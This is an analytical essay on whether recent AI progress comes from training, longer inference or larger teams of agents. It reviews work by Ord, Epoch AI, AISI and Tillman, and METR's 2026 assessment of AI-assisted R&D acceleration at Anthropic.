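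A language model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, falls as a power law during pretraining. Naam says that many scores rise roughly logarithmically as models get more time to think. In his view, the clearest evidence on larger teams shows gains that are logarithmic or one step weaker. He concludes that more agents solve many problems faster but help much less with harder ones, and he counts this among the steepest diminishing returns in AI.

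His claim may seem to conflict with Ord's, since a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 is a power law, two rungs higher than the bottom. But Ord's λ describes speed and Naam's ladder describes scores, and one can follow from the other. Suppose a single agent's score rises with the logarithm of the time t it has worked:

S = a + b log₁₀ t

N agents get through N^λ times as much useful work in the same time, so their score is

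S = a + b log₁₀ t + λb log₁₀ N

If running an agent ten times as long adds 10 points, and a team's speed grows as the number of agents to the power λ = 0.6, then ten times as many agents add 6 points. A team's speed can therefore follow a power law while its score grows logarithmically, even if the team reaches no result that a single agent couldn't reach with more time. When the benchmark also has a ceiling, the curves for teams of different sizes meet near the top, much as they did for Opus 5.5.

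If a team could reach results that a single agent cannot, its score would level off above the single agent's and stay there however long both worked. Most published comparisons can't show this, because they use scores from a single moment or end before the scores level off.

Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like and expects to revise his view as more arrives. A gain from 88% to 93% on BrowseComp may also be larger than it looks if the remaining questions are the hardest ones. Smith, who introduces the essay, isn't sure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving so steadily.

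### When there is a deadline

A common reply to Naam is that when time is short, working faster puts more results within reach. Understanding AI makes this point about fields where people can trade between speed and reach.

Based on the table of speed-ups, a team of 10,000 agents with an 88-hour deadline can finish any problem that would take one agent up to about one year if λ is 0.5, or about six years if λ is 0.7. One agent could finish the shortest of these problems within 88 hours without the team, and neither could finish problems beyond the upper limit in time. Whether the team adds much therefore depends on how many worthwhile problems lie in between, which nobody has counted.

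Whether a team can achieve something a single agent cannot also depends on who set the deadline. A company has to repair a flaw in its software before attackers find it, so a team that does this in a day has achieved something that an agent working for a month could not. In the Opus 5.5 test, Anthropic chose the two-hour mark. If it had chosen 20 hours instead, the advantage of 100 agents over ten would have shrunk or vanished. The smaller team would have been better value for someone who could wait a week for the answer.

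### Teams of different models

Copies of one model share its blind spots, which a mixed team might avoid. For this reason, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that deep breakthroughs will come from varied groups of AI agents and that the field pays too much attention to building the single best model.

According to a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, a varied group can be expected to outperform a group of experts on a sufficiently difficult problem. Each problem solver improves a solution step by step until their method finds nothing better. Experts with similar methods tend to get stuck at the same point. Someone with a different method may be worse on average but still see the next step from there, after which the experts can carry on. For example, Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images of DNA showed what shapes were possible, and James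 Watson and Francis Crick, who had other tools, used them to work out the double helix.

Singer and Garzino Demo also think that a varied group keeps pursuing unpopular ideas for longer. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential 1950s study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few researchers kept looking and eventually proved that bacteria were the cause. Another benefit they see is that some members of a group can be cautious and others bold, which is easier than making one member both.

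A team of different AI models could solve problems that copies of one model cannot. Suppose that, of 100 problems, model A can solve 60 with enough attempts and model B can solve 55, and that 40 of these are the same. Any number of copies of A, or one copy run repeatedly, will solve at most 60. A team that includes both models can solve 75, and perhaps a few more that need an idea from each. This gain comes from adding a second model, which is a change in M in the formula P = f(M, N, T), so it doesn't support the claim that 10,000 copies of the same model can do what one cannot.

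Copies of one model can still be given different information about a job. The Decoder reports that Cursor tried three kinds of reviewer for its agents' code. One saw the full record of how the agent had written the code, another saw only the result, and a third saw only the project as a whole. None caught every mistake, but they were more reliable together. OpenAI also gave its groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to create variety. Such measures help when an agent has been looking in the wrong place, but not when it needs an idea that the model would never produce.

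Working in a group can also make results worse. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (Holme, 2026) argues that the analogy with human collective intelligence is hollow, because people in groups show collective stupidity as well. Singer and Garzino Demo's own sources support part of this objection. In models of scientific communities, tightly connected groups whose members all think alike settle on an early promising result before anyone has properly tried the alternatives. A swarm of identical copies that constantly message each other closely resembles such a group, so it may explore less widely than if the copies worked apart for a while.

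The evidence for the benefits of variety comes mostly from human science and from mathematical models of it. The Stanford comparison offers a little direct evidence. Its teams occasionally found answers that a single agent missed, but on equal budgets the wider search rarely gave them an overall advantage. Singer and Garzino Demo accept that current multi-agent systems don't fully provide the kind of variety they mean.

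## How much of the reasoning-model gain came from longer thinking

A single agent can also use more computation by thinking for longer, and laboratories took that route before they built large teams of agents. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 from 2024, is a language model trained with RL to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In the formula P = f(M, N, T), switching to such a model changes both M and T and leaves N at one. Proponents of both views claim the resulting gain, because RL produced the model but much of the computation happens after training, each time someone asks a question.

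In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord compares a model to an employee. Pretraining is like sending the employee to school and university, and inference compute is like giving the employee 100 minutes to write a report instead of ten. A laboratory pays for pretraining once, but someone has to pay for the extra inference compute every time the model is used, so Ord wanted to know how much of the recent improvement came from each.

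### Ord's decomposition

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), compared two Anthropic models. One was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model. The other was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. His method has four steps:

1. Plot the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it writes, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a straight line.
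2. Add the older model's score at the number of tokens it writes.
3. Read off the line what the reasoning model would score with that same number of tokens. The gap between the two models is the effect of RL.
4. Credit the rest of the gain to longer thinking.

On MATH level 5, the hardest part of the MATH benchmark, the reasoning model would score about 6 points more than the older one if both used the same number of tokens. Letting it use up to 30 times as many tokens added another 28 points. The analysis also covered GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME competition.

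| Benchmark | Effect of RL | Longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The third step distinguishes this estimate from an earlier one by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, whose data Ord used. They measured the effect of RL by switching off the reasoning model's thinking, and credited RL with about half the gain. Even with thinking off, the reasoning model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so part of the gain they credited to RL came from longer thinking.

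Ord concludes that most of the gain came from the extra tokens. Getting all 34 points on MATH costs about 30 times as much per answer. He admits that the AIME figure is somewhat extreme because a straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, but says RL still accounts for much less of the gain than the extra tokens do if the line is curved.

### Who gets the 28 points

Ord's method counts the gain from training first and the gain from longer thinking second. Reversing the order would require the older model's score with 30 times as many tokens, which he doesn't have. If we assume the extra tokens wouldn't have improved the older model's score, longer thinking adds nothing when counted first, and training gets credit for all 34 points on MATH. Averaging the two orders then gives training 20 points and longer thinking 14.

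On the same assumption, training gets 16.5 of the 24 points on GPQA Diamond and 26.5 of the 49 on the mock AIME. The assumption guarantees training at least half of the credit. It is also a little harsh, because the tokens could have been spent on 30 short answers from the older model and a vote among them, which usually helps somewhat in mathematics.

Ord acknowledges that the two causes interact, writing that RL taught the model to make productive use of longer chains of thought. The order in which he counts them suits his question about the cost of running a model that a company already owns. It is less suited to explaining the history of AI progress, because laboratories began with only the older model.

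The evidence is also narrow and getting old. It covers one pair of models from one company on three short-answer tests, and the newer model was released in early 2025. Ord would have liked to compare successive generations of reasoning models, but outsiders can't easily do so because published models also differ in ways unrelated to RL.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

Ord's follow-up, *How well does RL scale* (2025), examines what happens as laboratories add more RL. It starts from two graphs of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much inference compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raises it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the improvement from 100 times as much inference compute.

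Later models fit this pattern. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. On two benchmarks, o3 also needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, though OpenAI hasn't said how much RL it used for GPT-5.

Scaling up RL was still inexpensive at first because labs started from so little. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times that cost. A chart from xAI suggested that RL already cost as much as pretraining for Grok 4 in July 2025. From that level, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord therefore expected inexpensive gains from RL to end soon, leaving longer thinking as the main way to improve results with more computation.

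A commenter on *How well does RL scale* objects that the slopes compare RL training with longer thinking only where more thinking still helps. The commenter argues that training raises the level of performance at which more thinking stops helping, so GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 when both have enormous thinking budgets. Ord replies that he doesn't expect anyone to give up RL, but that companies can't use it to escape rising costs, because most of its benefit comes only when someone pays for the longer thinking.

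*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, supports the commenter. It finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget, and that every generation of models stops improving after a certain number of tokens, so the best results require both more training and longer thinking. Within limits, a developer can substitute thinking for training, but a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same score.

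### The falling price of a score

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a direct reply to Ord, accepts that more thinking is often cheaper than more RL for improving on tasks a model can already solve. It also accepts that RL opens up new tasks largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but adds that some of these tasks were previously out of reach with any amount of inference compute.

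The main disagreement is whether the cost lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Because its tokens cost more, the price of that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch's rough estimate of the general trend is a five- to tenfold fall in price each year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

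Distillation, better chips and models that reach the same answer with fewer words all lower the price of a given benchmark score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025), which uses a large collection of current and past prices, also finds that this price has fallen remarkably fast. Epoch warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend because they favour distilled models.

Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its graphs, the graphs have few data points, and a better algorithm can change the slope. In one study of smaller training runs, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a newer RL method as with an older one. Laboratories had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a tiny part of their spending.

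Ord considered falling costs in the comments on *How well does RL scale*, before Epoch replied. He argues that when computing becomes ten times cheaper, companies can give each question ten times as much of it for the same price. They would use efficiency gains, which he puts at about threefold a year, for longer thinking instead of lower bills. He doubts that companies could charge much more, because many consumers pay less than a dollar a day and few could pay $1,000 a day for a model that used 1,000 times as much computation.

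In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, on the day Epoch's reply appeared, Ord predicted only a slight slowdown in 2026 and a more noticeable one from 2027. The two positions are compatible because Epoch is mostly describing the price of a score that leading models have already reached, while Ord is worried about the price of the next one. Cheaper tokens don't change how much of the original gain came from thinking, but a model that gets the old score with an eighth of the tokens shows that training can later replace some of that thinking.

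### Longer thinking and longer tasks

A model may also use more tokens because its task is larger. A 50-page report takes more writing than a one-page summary, even if the writer thinks no harder about each sentence. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that people confuse larger tasks with longer thinking, and that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable growth in thinking.

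In a separate post, Redwood Research looks at tasks that a leading model completes about half the time. The model does them for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that share hasn't risen as models have taken on longer tasks. If models had improved mainly by thinking more about each piece of work, we would expect the share to rise.

Data from AISI fit this account. The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A task ten times as long takes about five to ten times as many tokens. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that would take a skilled person an hour, and billions on one that would take a week.

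Redwood's objection doesn't affect Ord's original figures, because both Claude models answered the same questions. But the objection makes it risky to apply his percentages to later agents that spend hours on programming or research.

### Larger budgets for three generations of models

AISI also ran the best available test of how training changes the benefit of extra computation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave old and new models the same very large computation budgets and the same simple scaffold. Their main experiment used three versions of Anthropic's Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026.

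Each model made ten attempts at every task, with up to 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt depending on the benchmark. Three features of the set-up helped it use them:

- When an attempt's text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and carried on. This is context compaction.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five attempts it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only a neutral acknowledgement.
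- If the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, the attempt ended.

The paper also uses earlier AISI data, in which ten models attempted 71 short hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens each, and five models attempted a simulated attack on a company network with up to 100 million. The next table compares the largest token budget with the most that other testers usually allow. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields, TerminalBench tests command-line work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of real software tasks.

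| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look much smaller than the 25% in AISI's summary because the summary measures improvement from a starting point of 1 million tokens. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit, as were all ten on the hacking exercises. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, which newer models may have seen in training, and the paper gives a margin of error of 11 points either way.

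Some of the gain did not come from longer thinking in Ord's sense. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they weren't, so about half of the larger gain depended on that feedback. The scores also count an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later changed its answer. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks.

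### Do newer models gain more?

McFadyen and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare the models' release dates with their scores at the largest budget, and with their gains from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to succeed. The correlation is 1 if every newer model beats every older one and about 0 if age makes no difference.

| Benchmark | Release date and final score | Release date and gain per tenfold increase |
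|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| TerminalBench | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| HealthBench | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Newer models clearly gained more from extra tokens in hacking, mathematics and command-line work. A correlation of 0.60 across six models means that the newer model gained more in 12 of the 15 possible pairs. On Humanity's Last Exam, newer models scored higher but didn't gain noticeably more from a larger budget. MIRI also found no consistent trend in the gain per token, although larger models got more out of each token on harder and longer tasks. Newer models therefore seem to have the greatest advantage where an agent can work for a long time and test its work.

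Measured hacking ability depends heavily on the token budget. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the leading models can complete 80% of hacking tasks that take a human about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. Progress over the past year also looks about 60% faster at the larger budget.

The study also looked at whether newer models solve more tasks or solve the same ones with fewer tokens. It counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two attempts succeeded. Between the oldest and newest models, the estimated chance that an average task was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the hacking exercises and 25 on TerminalBench. On tasks within reach, the newest models used about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest in the hacking exercises and about two-thirds as many on TerminalBench.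 Token use did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

These results suggest that bigger token budgets weren't the main cause of the last year's progress. The older models had the same budgets but usually couldn't use them. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of models' attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model was repeating itself, with tokens left over. But the newer models showed their full advantage in mathematics and hacking only with budgets of millions of tokens, so an improvement from training may barely show up in tests with small budgets.

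### One long attempt or ten short ones

AISI's summary doesn't separate the results for longer attempts from those for additional attempts, but the paper does. McFadyen and colleagues took the largest token budget for each benchmark and compared how often one attempt would succeed with all the tokens and how often at least one of ten attempts would succeed with a tenth of the tokens each.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
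|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Ten short attempts did better than one long attempt on every benchmark, but the comparison overstates their advantage because it assumes that someone can pick out the successful one. That is a strong assumption for HealthBench, where the answers are medical advice. On the three benchmarks where agents use tools, splitting the token budget helped only when the budget was close to the maximum. With smaller budgets, each attempt ran out of tokens before making any real progress.

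The advantage of ten attempts was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. Better training has therefore made independent copies less useful compared with one copy that works for longer, at least at these budgets. The experiment didn't include teams that exchange messages, so this result may not apply to them.

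### Thinking beyond the training budget

If training determines how well a model uses extra tokens, it may also determine how many it can use. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, separates the gains from computation within the range used in training from the gains beyond it. Suppose a model never writes more than 100,000 tokens on a task during RL. It may improve with more tokens only up to 100,000, or it may keep improving with a million or a billion. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

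He sets the boundary at a compute budget chosen so that tasks exceeding it use at most 1% of all training compute. This keeps a few unusually long training tasks from affecting the classification. He then describes a model's extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of the boundary at which improvement stops. The slope compares the gains beyond the boundary with those the earlier trend would predict.

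In an invented example, an old model scores 50 at its training boundary of 100,000 tokens, after gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. If that trend continued, it would score 70 with 10 million tokens. With a slope of 0.5, or half the earlier gain per tenfold increase, it would score 60. If it gained nothing beyond the boundary, it would stay at 50.

Tillman thinks that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could extrapolate little or not at all, and that laboratories began to master extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to work best where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and hacking. Those are two of the fields where AISI saw newer models gain most from large budgets. But we can't tell from AISI's results whether these models were extrapolating, because the laboratories don't publish how many tokens they use per task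 in training. The newer models may instead have trained on longer tasks.

This distinction changes how we should read Ord's decomposition. Suppose a new model follows the same curve as the old one in the example, but longer training tasks have moved its boundary to 10 million tokens, where it scores 70. The two models are equal at 100,000 tokens, so under Ord's method all 20 points would count as gains from longer thinking and none as gains from RL. But if the old model can't extrapolate, giving it 10 million tokens gains nothing. If it extrapolates with a slope of 0.5, a company can get half the improvement by giving it more tokens, without training anything.

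If models can't extrapolate to longer reasoning than they were trained on, laboratories have to keep training them on longer tasks, which soon becomes expensive. Eight attempts at each of 10,000 tasks take 8 billion tokens if each attempt uses 100,000, and 800 billion if each uses 10 million. Longer thinking would then help only as far as the latest training had prepared the model for it, and most of the resulting gain should be credited to training. If models can extrapolate, using more computation after training can produce results far beyond any they reached during training, and safety tests with ordinary compute budgets may miss those results.

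Tillman applies the same idea to the number of agents in a team. The Navier–Stokes run used about 130 billion output tokens on one problem. Eight attempts at a single training task of that size would take more than a trillion tokens, so OpenAI's model probably trained almost entirely on much smaller tasks. If so, running thousands of copies still helped on a problem far larger than those the model had trained on. This supports the copies view, although the ability to work so far beyond its training was already in the weights that every copy shared.

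## Why measured progress sped up in 2024 and late 2025

Speed-ups in progress are another kind of evidence, because we can compare their dates with what laboratories were doing at the time. The best-known measures show that the pace of progress roughly doubled among the leading models in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Most people attribute the 2024 speed-up to reasoning models. People disagree about the cause of the later one, though many attribute it to AI systems helping to build their successors.

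### What the index measures

Both speed-ups appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model. Epoch combines many benchmarks because each one is useful only for a while, being too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. The method resembles one used for school exams, which estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. A model with capability C should score about

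score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the scores at once, which lets it compare two models that never took the same test. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in degrees Celsius.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a is 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, and one at 150 should score 73%. If the weaker model reached 73% on this and similar tests by thinking for much longer, its index score would be 150, even though its weights hadn't changed. In the formula P = f(M, N, T), the index measures P. Reasoning models are normally tested with their long chains of thought, so a rise in the index can come from T as well as M. Most benchmark scores come from a single agent,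 but if a tester ran a team of agents or kept the best of several attempts, N would affect the index too.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, points out that values from Anthropic's own version, AECI, aren't directly comparable with Epoch's because AECI uses internal benchmarks as well as public ones. Anthropic hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to tell whether its newer models had larger token budgets on the internal tests.

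### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at around the time reasoning models arrived. On the fourth, an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted the whole period best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Recent RL hasn't concentrated on such conditions, so the lack of a speed-up there is consistent with RL having caused the speed-up elsewhere. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

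METR, an evaluation group, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, says the old estimate was that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Since 2024 it has grown about tenfold a year. It now doubles roughly 1.9 times as often, so its growth has sped up by about as much as the ECI's.

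Reasoning models were trained differently and also thought for longer, and Ord attributes most of the early gain to the longer thinking. Both changes improved what a single copy could do, so the 2024 speed-up provides little support for the view that gains come from running more copies.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about the later speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

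METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times the old pace or as high as 3 times. This conclusion is based mainly on the AECI, which has grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

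Earlier figures from Anthropic were lower. The company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Opus 5.5, according to the newsletter thezvi. In its system card for Haiku 5.5, the estimate was 1.7 times. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of those models as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

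Anthropic had also been more cautious in public than in private. Its public risk report in August described the boost from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but says that they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

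METR's staff hadn't expected to find a substantial speed-up, according to thezvi, so they probably weren't looking for confirmation of what they already believed.

### How much of it came from AI

METR guesses that most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, is due to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. It reasons partly by elimination. Gains tend to get harder as a field progresses, so the pace shouldn't double unless some input grows much faster than before. METR is confident that training compute, the obvious candidate, didn't start growing faster. The use of AI did increase greatly, and METR found the interviews and staff surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

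The surveys are weak evidence. In informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to Infobae, METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that AI mainly assists people and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions.

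The 80% is a share of the speed-up, which is only part of current progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the additional 1, or 40% of current progress. Under the same guess, AI's share would be 18% at the lower pace of 1.3 that METR considers possible, and 53% at the higher pace of 3. These shares exclude any help from AI that was already part of the old pace.

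The finding about training compute also doesn't rule out a sharp rise in RL compute. If a laboratory's total training compute triples every year and the share used for RL rises from 5% to 40% within one year, its RL compute grows 24-fold in that year, while the total grows no faster than before. METR saw figures for several types of training, so it may have checked for such a shift, but we can't tell from its public finding. The finding also doesn't show whether newer models used more tokens when Anthropic tested them.

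Hiring is another possible cause. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, counts 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report. Two mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher's favoured explanation appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". METR says that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

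### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are quite uncertain about them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

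Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. But he argues, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own, although it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

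Anthropic and METR both have a stake in the finding. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress appeals to investors, although the finding was awkward for its chief executive, who had just called for the industry to slow down. METR took no payment, but it received free tokens and depends on companies for future access. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

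METR also says its estimate could be wrong, partly because the AECI favours tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this problem affects AI forecasts generally. He says the length of real tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark extrapolations had predicted. His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and Google, so it doesn't contradict METR's figures for Anthropic, but it is a reason not to assume that a doubling on benchmarks means a doubling in usefulness.

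The estimate could also be too low. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and that the AECI has sometimes understated improvements in real-world impact.

### A jump or a steeper slope

A single large improvement can look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points every year, and one unusually good model adds 7 more. Progress that year appears to be about 1.5 times as fast as usual. If the models gain only the usual 15 points the next year, the average over the two years falls to about 1.2 times the usual pace.

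Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, may have been such a jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates the model's score from Anthropic's graph at about 161, compared with 153 for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. An eight-point gain had previously taken about six months. The estimated speed-up also depended heavily on where Anthropic placed the start of the new trend. Starting it at Opus 4.5 raised the slope from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, while starting it one model later, at Opus 4.6, raised it from 15.7 to 67.4.

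The later models make a jump alone less likely. thezvi accepts that, with public models only, one can argue for a step at Mythos and no other change of pace, but says that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay refitted METR's data with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards, and found that this matched the points quite well. These are the main estimates:

| Data and method | New pace relative to the old |
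|---|---|
| Anthropic, new trend from Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic, new trend from Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR, range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a steeper slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same but with the slope changing ten weeks later | 1.69 |

The ten-week delay allows for the time between a company getting a better model and that model's help showing up in the next one, since researchers have to learn to use it and training takes a while. If Mythos caused the speed-up by helping with research, the effect should come after Mythos, but METR's trend starts about six months before Mythos was announced. dprkay tentatively thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one.

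This refit is one reader's work with a few uncertain points. dprkay also suggests that the index may tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models. Still, almost every method shows some speed-up. There is good evidence that the pace increased, but much weaker evidence that it doubled.

### The same doubling, a year later

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, challenged METR's explanation in November 2026. It starts with the ECI of each laboratory's best models. The speed-up of 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose slope roughly doubled and whose models then led the field. Anthropic's slope didn't change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up.

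OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of progress each doubled once, about a year apart, with a fairly straight line before and after. The leading models therefore didn't speed up twice, which would have quadrupled the original rate. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to help from coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist asks why we shouldn't explain both doublings by large-scale reasoning RL, which would have reached Anthropic later.

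Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic was still making significant gains from pretraining while OpenAI relied on post-training an older base model, so Anthropic may have had more left to gain from RL. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as we would expect if the company adopted large-scale RL late. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says this gap could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

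The hypothesis also has a problem with timing. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, at least half a year before its trend changed. The hypothesis therefore depends on the RL having been large-scale, and Anthropic hasn't published how much RL compute it used for each model. The public data are also too sparse to date the change precisely. nostalgebraist sees it in the ordinary ECI in late 2025, whereas a step at Mythos would put it in the spring of 2026.

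However, METR's explanation does not easily account for OpenAI's straight line. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if such help can double the pace of progress, we might expect a second speed-up there. The benefits of RL may have been fading at OpenAI while help from AI grew, so that the two roughly cancelled out. Or Anthropic may have used its agents more effectively. There is little public evidence for either possibility.

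METR and nostalgebraist could both be partly right, since RL could have started the speed-up in late 2025 and AI assistance could be sustaining it now. METR's 80% applies to October 2026, and the group thinks AI's contribution has grown over time. If large-scale RL was the main cause, Anthropic's progress should stay at about its new pace, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause and the assistants keep improving, the pace should rise again, unless progress gets harder just as quickly.

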